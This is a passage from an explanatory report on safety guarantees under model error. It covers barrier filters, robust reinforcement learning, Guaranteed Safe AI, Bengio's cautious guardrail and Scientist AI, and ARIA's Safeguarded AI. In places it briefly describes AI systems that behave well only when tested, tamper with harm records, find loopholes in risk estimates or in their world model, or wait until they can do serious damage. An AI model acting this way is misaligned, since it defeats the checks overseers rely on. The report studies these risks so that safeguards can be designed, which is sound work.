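The methods also differ in how soon an engineer would notice the error. The machine behaves exactly like its model until it breaks, after about 1,000 steps on average. With the truck, an engineer could detect the excess noise from sensor readings without any failure. A standard deviation measured over 100 steps is typically within about 7 per cent of the true value, so an increase of 40 per cent would be clear after ten seconds of driving.

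Test runs can provide a similar warning if the engineer keeps scoring new data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests ranking each new score among the old ones, since a series of extreme ranks points to a shift. A monitor can also predict violations during the run. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares monitors built on the worst-case and adaptive forms of conformal prediction, and notes that the adaptive guarantee is slightly weaker.

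### Barrier filters under deliberate mismatch

*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) gives an early comparison of learned certificates with robust model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead against the worst disturbance in a set, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Dawson, Qin and colleagues trained neural networks to satisfy the safety and stability conditions for a range of masses and other parameters, then simulated both controllers with random parameters from that range. With learned certificates, a Segway and a docking satellite stayed safe in every trial, compared with 21 and 39 per cent of trials under predictive control. A drone flying around obstacles in two dimensions reached its goal without a collision in 83 per cent of trials with learned certificates and 53 per cent with predictive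 control. Both methods were always safe on two hovering tasks.

The comparison was unfair to the predictive controller in one way and favored it in two others. The controller used a linear approximation of each system, which works poorly for strongly nonlinear tasks. But it received a safe path to follow in the three navigation tasks, and the simulation paused while it computed each 100-millisecond step, which took roughly 190 to 340 milliseconds. The parameters never left the assumed range, so the experiment doesn't show what happens outside it.

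Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, isolate the effect of the margin. Their controllers start with a wrong model and improve it while running. For a pole on a cart, the model made the cart 50 per cent too heavy and the pole half its real mass and 20 per cent too short. For a drone, the model made the mass 20 per cent too low and omitted wind. The researchers ran each version 100 times and counted a run as safe only if h stayed above zero throughout training.

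| Version | Cart: safe runs | Cart: average lowest h | Drone: safe runs | Drone: average lowest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | −1.69 | 0% | −0.26 |
| Barrier filter, no margin | 19% | −0.013 | 0% | −0.029 |
| Barrier filter, adaptive conformal margin | 100% | 0.042 | 98% | 0.01 |

The filter without a margin allowed frequent but shallow violations, as the floor argument predicts. At zero speed, its lowest value of h, −0.013, puts the cart 1.6 centimetres outside a safe region that extends 2.5 metres from the centre. Without a filter, the corresponding distance is 1.6 metres. A small margin is enough to remove nearly all of the filter's violations.

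The designers set the conformal error level at 2 per cent, and the drone was unsafe in 2 per cent of runs. The two figures match by coincidence, because the error level applies to the long-run share of steps, while the result is a share of whole runs.

### Does adaptation reduce the cost of caution?

Adaptive filters, like the Segway's in the third section, try to learn the model error so that they can use a smaller margin. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) compares a worst-case robust filter, older adaptive filters that assume a particular form of error, and a new method. The new method trains a neural network on the error during the run and adds a conformal margin for the network's remaining error.

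In the simulation, the robot tries to follow a circle inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter has to intervene constantly. An unknown force alternately pulls the robot towards the obstacle and pushes it away. In the physical test, a 38-gram drone flies a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The table gives averages over ten simulated and five real trials, with ranges where there were several versions.

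| Filter | Simulation: time outside safe set | Simulation: average distance (m) | Wind: time outside safe set | Wind: average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, worst case | 0% | 1.59 | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Older adaptive | 42–47% | 0.11–0.33 | 53% | 0.06 |
| New, approximate margin | 0% | 0.36 | 0.4–1.4% | 0.16–0.18 |
| New, proved margin | 0% | 2.62 | not tested | not tested |

The older adaptive filters could work when the force was constant and the designers had tuned them for it. In the single-obstacle simulation, a tuned filter stayed safe against a steady pull. The older filters failed when the force changed over time, which broke the assumption about the error that they relied on.

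The new method is a clear improvement over them, but its proof explains little of its success. The version that kept close to the obstacle estimates the model error from differences between successive measurements, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. The version with a proved margin stayed further from the obstacle than the simple robust filter did. In the simulations, that margin had a target coverage of only 60 per cent, which is far too low to explain runs without a violation. Feedback probably explains much of the success, as with the truck.

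The plain robust filter was the safest in the real wind. In the flights with a pre-trained network, Pan and colleagues measured the drone outside its safe set for 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of the time, or up to about two seconds of a 150-second flight, although they describe safety as preserved throughout.

### Robust policies under deliberate mismatch

A policy trained for robustly high reward can still violate a separate safety constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on small problems with a Kullback–Leibler uncertainty set. The first optimised the worst-case reward and ignored the constraint, the second enforced the constraint only on the nominal model, and the third, the paper's own, enforced it for every transition kernel in the set. Only the third met the constraint in a gambling problem and a frozen-lake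 navigation problem. All three met it in another problem, where the constraint was easy to satisfy. The constraint was on an expected total, so meeting it doesn't bound the probability of a failure.

Robustly trained policies can also work outside the conditions they were trained for. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) trained simulated drones to carry loads of up to 0.25 kilograms on cables up to half a metre long, then tested them with 0.5 kilograms on a one-metre cable and disturbances up to twice as large. An ordinary policy crashed in 40 per cent of episodes, a policy trained on randomly varied dynamics in 12 per cent, and their distributionally robust policy in none. In familiar conditions, the robust policy's tracking error was almost the same as the ordinary policy's (7.6 against 7.5 centimetres).

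With 20 episodes per method, a policy that crashes in 12 per cent of episodes would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing all 20 without a crash. The load and cable were also outside the training range, so the result is evidence for the policy but not for a certificate.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, is less encouraging. It implemented 23 learning algorithms and evaluated them under 273 kinds and sizes of disturbance. In the main comparison of 20 algorithms, the robust ones scored higher on average than the standard ones at every level of shift, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the harshest. Both groups got much worse as the shifts grew. Methods didn't reliably do best on the kind of error they were designed for.

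In the benchmark's walking task, delays cut the scores of the strongest robust algorithms by about two thirds. The same kind of error made the truck's barrier filter fail. In a drawer-opening task, two policies for a robot arm performed equally well, but one stayed within its joint-strain limit in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none. The safer policy was trained with a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes, while the other was only trained under varied dynamics.

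An earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), covers more than 60 tasks with disturbed observations, actions, rewards and dynamics, and also finds that current algorithms have serious weaknesses.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests every type of guarantee on one task. The *RobustRLlib* benchmark omits barrier filters and conformal certificates, and the barrier studies omit robust Markov decision processes.

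The closest direct comparison across types of guarantee is statistical. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to find a threshold that, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of future scores stay below. To protect against sampling error, conformal prediction picks a higher-ranked score, while the distributionally robust method adds a radius to the score. With 1,000 samples from five known distributions, one standard conformal correction set the threshold 4 to 22 per cent too high on average, compared with 3 to 10 per cent for the robust method.

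That advantage depends on radii that Long and colleagues tuned for each distribution. On evenly spread scores, when they used a radius proven to be valid, the robust method was more cautious than all three conformal corrections they tried. If a shift can then move every score by up to η, both methods raise the threshold by η, so neither handles the shift better.

A similar comparison for control could build on Wang and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car. They kept the task and the safety filter the same, changed only the certificate, and ran 100 trials of each. With each of three learned certificates, the car avoided collisions in 99 to 100 per cent of trials on the harder of the two tasks. To compare losses under model error, an experimenter would also have to give the simulated car different brakes or tyres from the model's, and provide each method with the same data and the same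 prior knowledge of the error. Because the experimenter chooses the noise in a simulator, they could also convert barrier margins into failure probabilities and put them on the same scale as the other guarantees.

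## Which safety cases for advanced AI rest on a model of the world?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A certificate for a truck's following distance is one part of the safety case for allowing the truck on the road. The other parts cover the sensors, the maintenance and the reasons for trusting the model.

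Safety cases come from hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator would have to show that the installation was safe, not just that it complied with a list of regulations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers should also have to show that their AI systems are safe once those systems are capable enough to be dangerous.

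### Tests of the system or proofs about a model

A safety case for an AI system can rest on tests. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, so it probably fails less than once per million miles in similar conditions. By the counting rule in the sixth section, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is nearer three per million miles. The conditions may also change, for example if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

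General-purpose systems are harder to test because nobody can list all the situations they will face. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A system that recognises when it is being tested could also behave well only during tests.

One approach is to write down a world model and prove that the AI system stays within agreed limits in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

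As of late 2026, developers of the leading general-purpose models still support their safety claims with tests for dangerous abilities, attempts by outsiders to provoke misbehaviour, and monitoring of the models in use. Proofs about a world model remain a research proposal for these systems, although engineers already use such proofs for narrower systems such as aircraft controllers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

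Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces a guarantee that others can audit.

Their definition sets three conditions:

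1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and over-approximates them where feasible.

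In the formal version, the system is a policy π, which turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number, possibly as a range. The system passes if the result lies within a permissible set. For example, if ψ is the probability of avoiding harm and the permissible set runs from 0.999 to 1, a verified range of 0.9995 to 1 passes, but a range of 0.99 to 1 fails even if the true value is 0.9999.

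Since m returns a separate set of distributions for each state and action, it is an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set like the one in the fourth section, and the guarantee has the same limits.

The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives the two ends of each scale and one level between them.

| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
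|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for failures that also looks at the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

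A learned black-box simulator, like the one in which Singh's robot policies learned to walk, is only at level 1. Strong guarantees require a verifier of at least level 8, which quantifies how much of the space of possible situations it hasn't covered. A single system can mix levels. For example, an engineer might prove a property of a sensor for every possible world but use a much weaker model of the people around it.

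Good predictions alone don't make a world model suitable for a safety case. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a discussion from the University of York, points out that current models mostly learn statistical patterns. They often leave out the assumptions behind a safety claim, the bounds on uncertainty and the causal relationships. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case requires knowing how the risk changes if visibility worsens during a journey. The truck driver in the sixth section, who held speed only on dry roads, shows how far a correlation can differ from the effect of an action.

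### Provisions for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be imperfect and suggest several ways to handle this.

An over-approximate model includes more possible behaviour than the real world contains, as a large uncertainty set does. This is useful for modelling people, because no one can predict them accurately. The model can list each person's possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and the verifier checks the policy against every one. In the truck example, the driver ahead might brake at any rate the tyres allow. But if pedestrians in the model can step out anywhere at any moment, the truck is safe only when parked.

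The world model should also express both Bayesian uncertainty, where the possibilities can be assigned probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where there is no basis for assigning them. The drone's designers in the fourth section treated their uncertainty about the wind as Bayesian and their uncertainty about the mass as Knightian.

A footnote in the paper gives a simple rule for what remains. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, it should satisfy it in reality with probability at least

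(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the overlap formula from the second section.

Finally, the system can compare its observations with the model while it runs and hand over control if they don't match. Switching off would be dangerous in a moving car, so the paper requires a trustworthy backup controller. In its driving example, the backup has to satisfy only a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Developers can also limit a deployment to a fixed period, after which the system stops unless it passes verification again. Each proof then has to cover a shorter period.

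### Screening an order for DNA

In one application the paper proposes, an AI system would decide which orders a DNA synthesis laboratory accepts. Most orders are for ordinary research, but some sequences could help somebody make a pathogen or a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues only outline the components, so the numbers here are illustrative.

1. The specification sets a limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance that an accepted sequence contributes to serious harm. It also requires the system to accept useful sequences.
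2. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For a particular order, it puts the chance of harm between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 2 million.
3. The verifier compares the upper end of this range with the limit. Since 1 in 2 million is below one in a million, the laboratory makes the sequence.
4. The next order resembles nothing in the data, so the upper end of its range is 1 in 10,000. The laboratory refuses it, although it is probably harmless.
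5. If an accepted sequence later turns out to be more toxic than the model allowed, the laboratory stops using the system and returns to human review.

The second step is the hardest. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physical laws don't determine. Someone has to infer those facts from data.

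The paper also suggests a narrower guarantee: DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. This avoids most of the biology, because the laboratory would need a proof about the machine's software and hardware, and a list of forbidden sequences. That proof is much more feasible, but it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

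When researchers learn a world model from data, many models may fit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping all the plausible models and judging each action by the most pessimistic one.

In one thought experiment, a committee's members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member's warning. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, the real risk can't exceed that estimate.

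In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method gives each one a weight:

1. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. After each observation, the method multiplies every weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It sorts the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the total weight of that theory and all those above it.
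4. It asks each remaining theory how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and rejects the action if the highest answer exceeds a limit.

Suppose four theories assess an action and the limit is 1 per cent.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm | Kept if α = 0.05? | Kept if α = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
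| D | 2% | 10% | No | Yes |

The weighted average is 0.64 per cent, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the action. The cautious method estimates 4 per cent if α = 0.05 and 10 per cent if α = 0.01, and rejects the action either way.

If the true theory has prior weight P, then with probability at least 1 − α/P, the highest estimate is never below the real probability of harm for any action. The proof uses the same reasoning as the e-values in the third section. Under the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight never grows on average. It starts at 1/P, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/P. If it never exceeds 1/α, the true theory's weight stays at or above α, and step 3 always keeps the theory because no total can exceed 1. If the four theories start with equal weights of 0.25, the bound holds with probability at least 80 per cent for α = 0.05 and 96 per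 cent for α = 0.01.

This result doesn't require independent observations. For observations that are independent, the paper also proves a simpler bound that uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm. That bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify the amount.

Both bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior weight above zero. If it is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior weight concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. These may all underestimate the harm.

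A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the method more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers and 1,024 possible reward rules. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, and each episode lasted up to 25 pulls. With equal prior weights, a 90 per cent guarantee requires α to be just under 0.0001. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At moderate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate.

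With a large α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the safer actions. When an action had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the method usually underestimated that chance, so the overall success rate did not reflect the failures in the cases that mattered most.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to stop the machine from exploding when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per pull, which can compound to 93 per cent over 25 pulls.

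The method could also protect the records of harm against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. Their predictions agree until somebody falsifies a record, so earlier data can't distinguish them, and a small enough α will usually keep both. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject even the first attempt at it. But the method is still far from a working safeguard. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories and how to stop an AI agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

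### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to develop a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the safety argument, which depends on two features of the Predictor's training.

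The first is the way the training data represent text. If an author wrote that a drug is safe, the only fact recorded in the data is that the author wrote it. "The drug is safe" is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. People can then ask whether the drug is safe and get that estimate rather than an imitation of what an author would say.

The second feature is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects after release. Otherwise, a system that forecasts bank runs might improve its score by causing one through its announcement. The developers can record real outcomes as data for a later training run, but they can't use those outcomes to select the current Predictor.

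When the system is in use, the Predictor also acts as a guardrail. It compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer, and withholds the answer if the difference in their logarithms exceeds a threshold. If the probability of harm is 0.3 per cent with the answer and 0.1 per cent without it, the difference is about 1.1, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

The guardrail fails if training happens to produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The main theorem bounds the chance of this:

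probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training makes some Predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

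The paper proves the inequality but gives only plausibility arguments that C and R are small. Major harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which should be rare by chance, and no training signal favours them.

The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the training data, rather than by danger in the real world. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may give it a low probability of harm, and the theorem will count a Predictor that agrees as safe. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The theorems also don't cover human misuse, mistakes caused by lack of data, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

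The two results therefore support different parts of a safety case. The 2024 result bounds real harm if the true theory is among the candidates. The 2026 result concerns whether training produces a Predictor that is faithful enough to its world model. A developer would need separate evidence that the world model is right. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. If an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor can estimate the consequences, but independent verification and operational controls are still necessary.

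### Where the work stands

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

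The programme has since moved away from that goal. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its verification tools. It also dropped a planned call for work on applications that control physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

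Nora Ammann then took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on Android devices.

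This change makes the world model much simpler. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating a program into another language, the model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The evidence that such proofs work in practice is also better. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But software proofs also depend on a model, and attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

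The tools should eventually support more kinds of systems, including power grids and medical devices. Ammann's plan includes ways to store and check certificates such as barrier functions and Lyapunov functions. Work on physical applications is at an earlier stage. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now developing and testing systems with industrial partners.

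LawZero, by contrast, still aims to make advanced AI itself safe, and its resources have grown quickly. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

Its published work so far consists mainly of theory and experiments on existing models. In one experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models (8 to 32 billion parameters) while they processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar disturbances in training, so the researchers suggest that models might learn to recognise when they are being trained. That would matter for safety cases based on tests, but the experiment did not examine the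 Scientist AI Predictor or its guarantee.

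## Would model error undermine those safety cases?

A safety case that rests on a proof about a world model is open to the following argument:

1. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right.
2. Any model of the open world is wrong somewhere.
3. Over many decisions, small errors can grow into a large risk.
4. Developers may not notice an error before it does serious harm.

If all four premises are true, developers could have a flawless proof and still have little reason to think their AI system is safe. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that their guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. They disagree with their critics about how much this matters.

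### Tests depend on assumptions too

A proof depends on its model, but relying on a test record also means assuming that future conditions will resemble past ones. Supporters of proofs add that outsiders can read and challenge each assumption in a written model, whereas the assumptions behind a series of tests often go unstated.

Tests do have one advantage here over proofs, which cover only what is in the model. Test results also include the effects of variables that nobody thought to measure.

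A proof also describes a design, and critics ask how a buyer can tell that a particular machine matches that design. A DNA synthesiser with a valid certificate could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a thorough inspection might require taking the machine apart. Supporters reply that a cryptographic signature can tie the proof to the exact software on the machine, but they concede that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

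### A model can be vague and still be true

Model error matters less if the model only bounds the system's behavior instead of predicting it exactly. For example, a model can correctly put a tank's temperature below 50 °C without predicting the exact temperature. A safety proof needs only bounds that are true and tight enough to rule out danger, which is why supporters emphasize over-approximate models.

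Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the most serious threats. They argue that in the DNA-screening example from the previous section, predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation.

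Supporters reply that the laboratory could show that a virus can't infect people without predicting the course of a disease. It could check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless in this respect. Each check concerns only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

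Predicting which proteins interact is much easier than simulating a body, but the predictions can still be wrong. With ten viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, the laboratory has to check 30,000 pairs. A dangerous virus may need only one of those pairs to interact, so if the method misses one real interaction in a hundred, about one such virus in a hundred gets through. The checks also cover only viral infection, so a gene that lets bacteria produce a toxin could pass all of them.

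### A million decisions

Suppose developers want model error to add at most 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster over a million decisions. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model and reality for any decision. By the formula in the second section, they need

1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≤ 0.01, and so ε must be at most about 0.00000001.

A million decisions isn't many. If ten million people each ask an AI system one question a day, it makes a million decisions in less than two and a half hours.

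The table shows how the permissible error shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials a tester must run to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures are at least that rare.

| Decisions | Permissible error per decision | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 300 million |

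At one trial per second, 300 million trials take nine and a half years, and they cover only one kind of situation.

Validating a model this way takes at least as much testing as testing the AI system directly. To show that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 100 runs of a million decisions each, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, which is also about 300 million decisions. The proof reduces testing only if developers can bound the model's error by other means, such as physics, or if they can use the same model many times. Direct testing must start over for each new version of an AI system, but a model that is accurate for every possible action can be used for all of them.

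The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every error leads to disaster. If only one error in a thousand does, the permissible error rises to 0.00001 per decision. Developers would then have to justify the figure of one in a thousand.

Combining several safeguards can also reduce the amount of testing. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous decision in a thousand, and they fail independently, all three miss only one in a billion. Testing each safeguard takes about 3,000 trials. But safeguards that share a world model can all fail for the same reason. If even 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that makes the other two fail as well, all three miss at least one dangerous decision in 100,000, ten thousand times as many as if they failed independently.

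### When errors don't add up

Feedback can stop errors from accumulating, as it did for the truck. Suppose an AI system orders medicine for a group of hospitals. Its demand forecast can be wrong by up to 100 packs a day, and each day's order corrects a tenth of any existing shortfall. By the floor calculation in the third section, the shortfall never exceeds 100/0.1 = 1,000 packs, so a reserve of 1,000 packs is enough for any number of days. This works because the hospitals can count their stock and order more. A laboratory that has shipped a dangerous DNA sequence has no similar way to correct its mistake.

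Supporters also suggest verifying an AI system only over short periods. One design, like Cherenson and colleagues' filter, pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simpler backup. The verifier only has to look about two steps ahead and show that the backup could still bring the system to safety.

This makes the proof easier and limits how far the model's predictions can drift before a new measurement. But it doesn't reduce the number of decisions, so the risk still adds up from period to period unless something between periods reduces it.

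A narrow domain has fewer situations for the model to get wrong. Supporters say their approach suits areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. They don't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on particular people's decisions.

Some critics say this concession weakens the whole proposal. They argue that its advocates cite general-purpose AI to explain why guarantees are necessary, but closed, well-understood domains to explain why they are feasible. Advocates reply that many narrow applications could together protect a lot, and that a very capable AI system could work on a narrow problem inside a secure container that releases only verified solutions. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the value and danger of advanced AI lies in tasks that people can specify precisely. These currently exclude conversation, persuasion and most office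 work.

### Noticing the error in time

A monitor that compares predictions with observations can catch common errors quickly. Suppose a model predicts that 1 per cent of deliveries will be late, but the real share is 3 per cent. After about 230 deliveries, the data will typically be 20 times more likely under the real rate than under the model's, and the system can switch to its backup.

If a guarantee depends on a model, it makes sense to keep checking the model, even for someone who believes the guarantee. Some critics disagree, arguing that nobody who believed in a guarantee would need a monitor.

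Rare errors are harder to catch. If the model rules out an event that happens once in 100 million decisions, a monitor can't detect the error until the event happens, which is too late if the event is a disaster. The online margin tests in the third section have the same weakness, because they also need many observations to certify a low risk.

Near misses can warn developers before a disaster happens. If there are on average 100 harmless near misses for every disaster of the same kind, and they occur independently, the chance that the disaster comes first is about 1 in 101. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by writing specifications with a buffer, so that the monitor raises an alarm well before any harm occurs. This doesn't work for a failure that has no milder form, or for an AI system that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

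### What may not carry over from control

Control engineers can often express a model's error in metres or degrees, but it is less clear how to measure the distance between the open world and a model of it. If a model predicts only whether customers will reply to an email, its total variation distance from reality might be 0.01. The distance might be close to 1 if the model also has to predict their exact words, because it could assign most of its probability to sentences that customers rarely write.

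A useful measure would count only the differences that affect safety, as the projected error does in the Segway experiment. The barrier function identifies those differences for the Segway, but for a general-purpose AI system, somebody would have to know in advance which features of a customer's reply could lead to harm.

Even with an agreed measure, a bound may be hard to justify. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that guarantees based on the distance between a model and reality usually require the model to be accurate everywhere. Realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions.

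Missing variables are also harder to handle in an open world. The engineers of the five-room building in the fourth section knew which influence they had left out and could bound it, but the designers of an AI system that gives advice on any subject have no comparable list of omissions.

An AI system that searches for good plans can also find the places where its model is wrong, as the robot policies did in learned simulators. Suppose one plan in a million looks safe in the model but is dangerous. A plan chosen at random is very unlikely to be one of these. But if the AI system compares ten million plans, about ten of them will look safe but be dangerous, and it may well choose one of those ten if the model overrates them.

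Supporters propose limiting the system's freedom of choice. If the verifier also requires a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the AI system can only provide that solution or refuse to answer. Where many solutions are acceptable, developers can limit how much information the choice contains. For example, a trusted program could draw 1,000 plans at random and let the AI system pick one. The chance that any of them is dangerous is then at most 1 in 1,000, however the system chooses. That is too high for a system that makes thousands of decisions, and the best of 1,000 random plans may be much worse than what the AI system could have found on its own.

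The AI system's actions can change the world the model describes. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot's past behaviour affects how people act around it. In another, traders study an AI system's past trades to find ways to profit at its expense. Data from before deployment can't show these reactions. The model can allow for them by including every plausible reaction, but this makes it harder to prove that any useful action is safe.

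Feedback, monitoring and retraining all correct errors after they appear. After some bridges collapsed in the 1870s, engineers could build better ones. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over an AI system might leave nobody able to try again. For failures like these, the model has to be accurate about the danger before the first one occurs.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The cautious guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed, described in the previous section, works only if the true theory is among its candidates. Appel and Kosoy argue that this is unrealistic in the physical world. An exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and an AI system can't compute what the whole world will do because the world is far more complex than the system. Since 2020, Appel and Kosoy have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant to avoid this assumption.

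Unlike an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, which gives every outcome a definite probability, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis M can leave some probabilities open. For each action a, it specifies a set M(a) of possible probability distributions over what happens next. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. M is true if the real distribution is always in this set, whatever has happened before. Within the set, the real distribution may change from one decision to the next and may depend on what the AI system did earlier. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

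The theory judges each action by its worst case, like a robust Markov decision process:

value(M) = max over actions a of [ min over distributions in M(a) of the expected reward ]

The system doesn't know at the start which hypotheses are true, so it has to learn from experience. Appel and Kosoy measure how well it does by its regret over T decisions:

regret = T × value(M) − expected total reward,

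where the expected reward is for the worst environment in which M is true. They look for algorithms that have low regret for every hypothesis on a given list.

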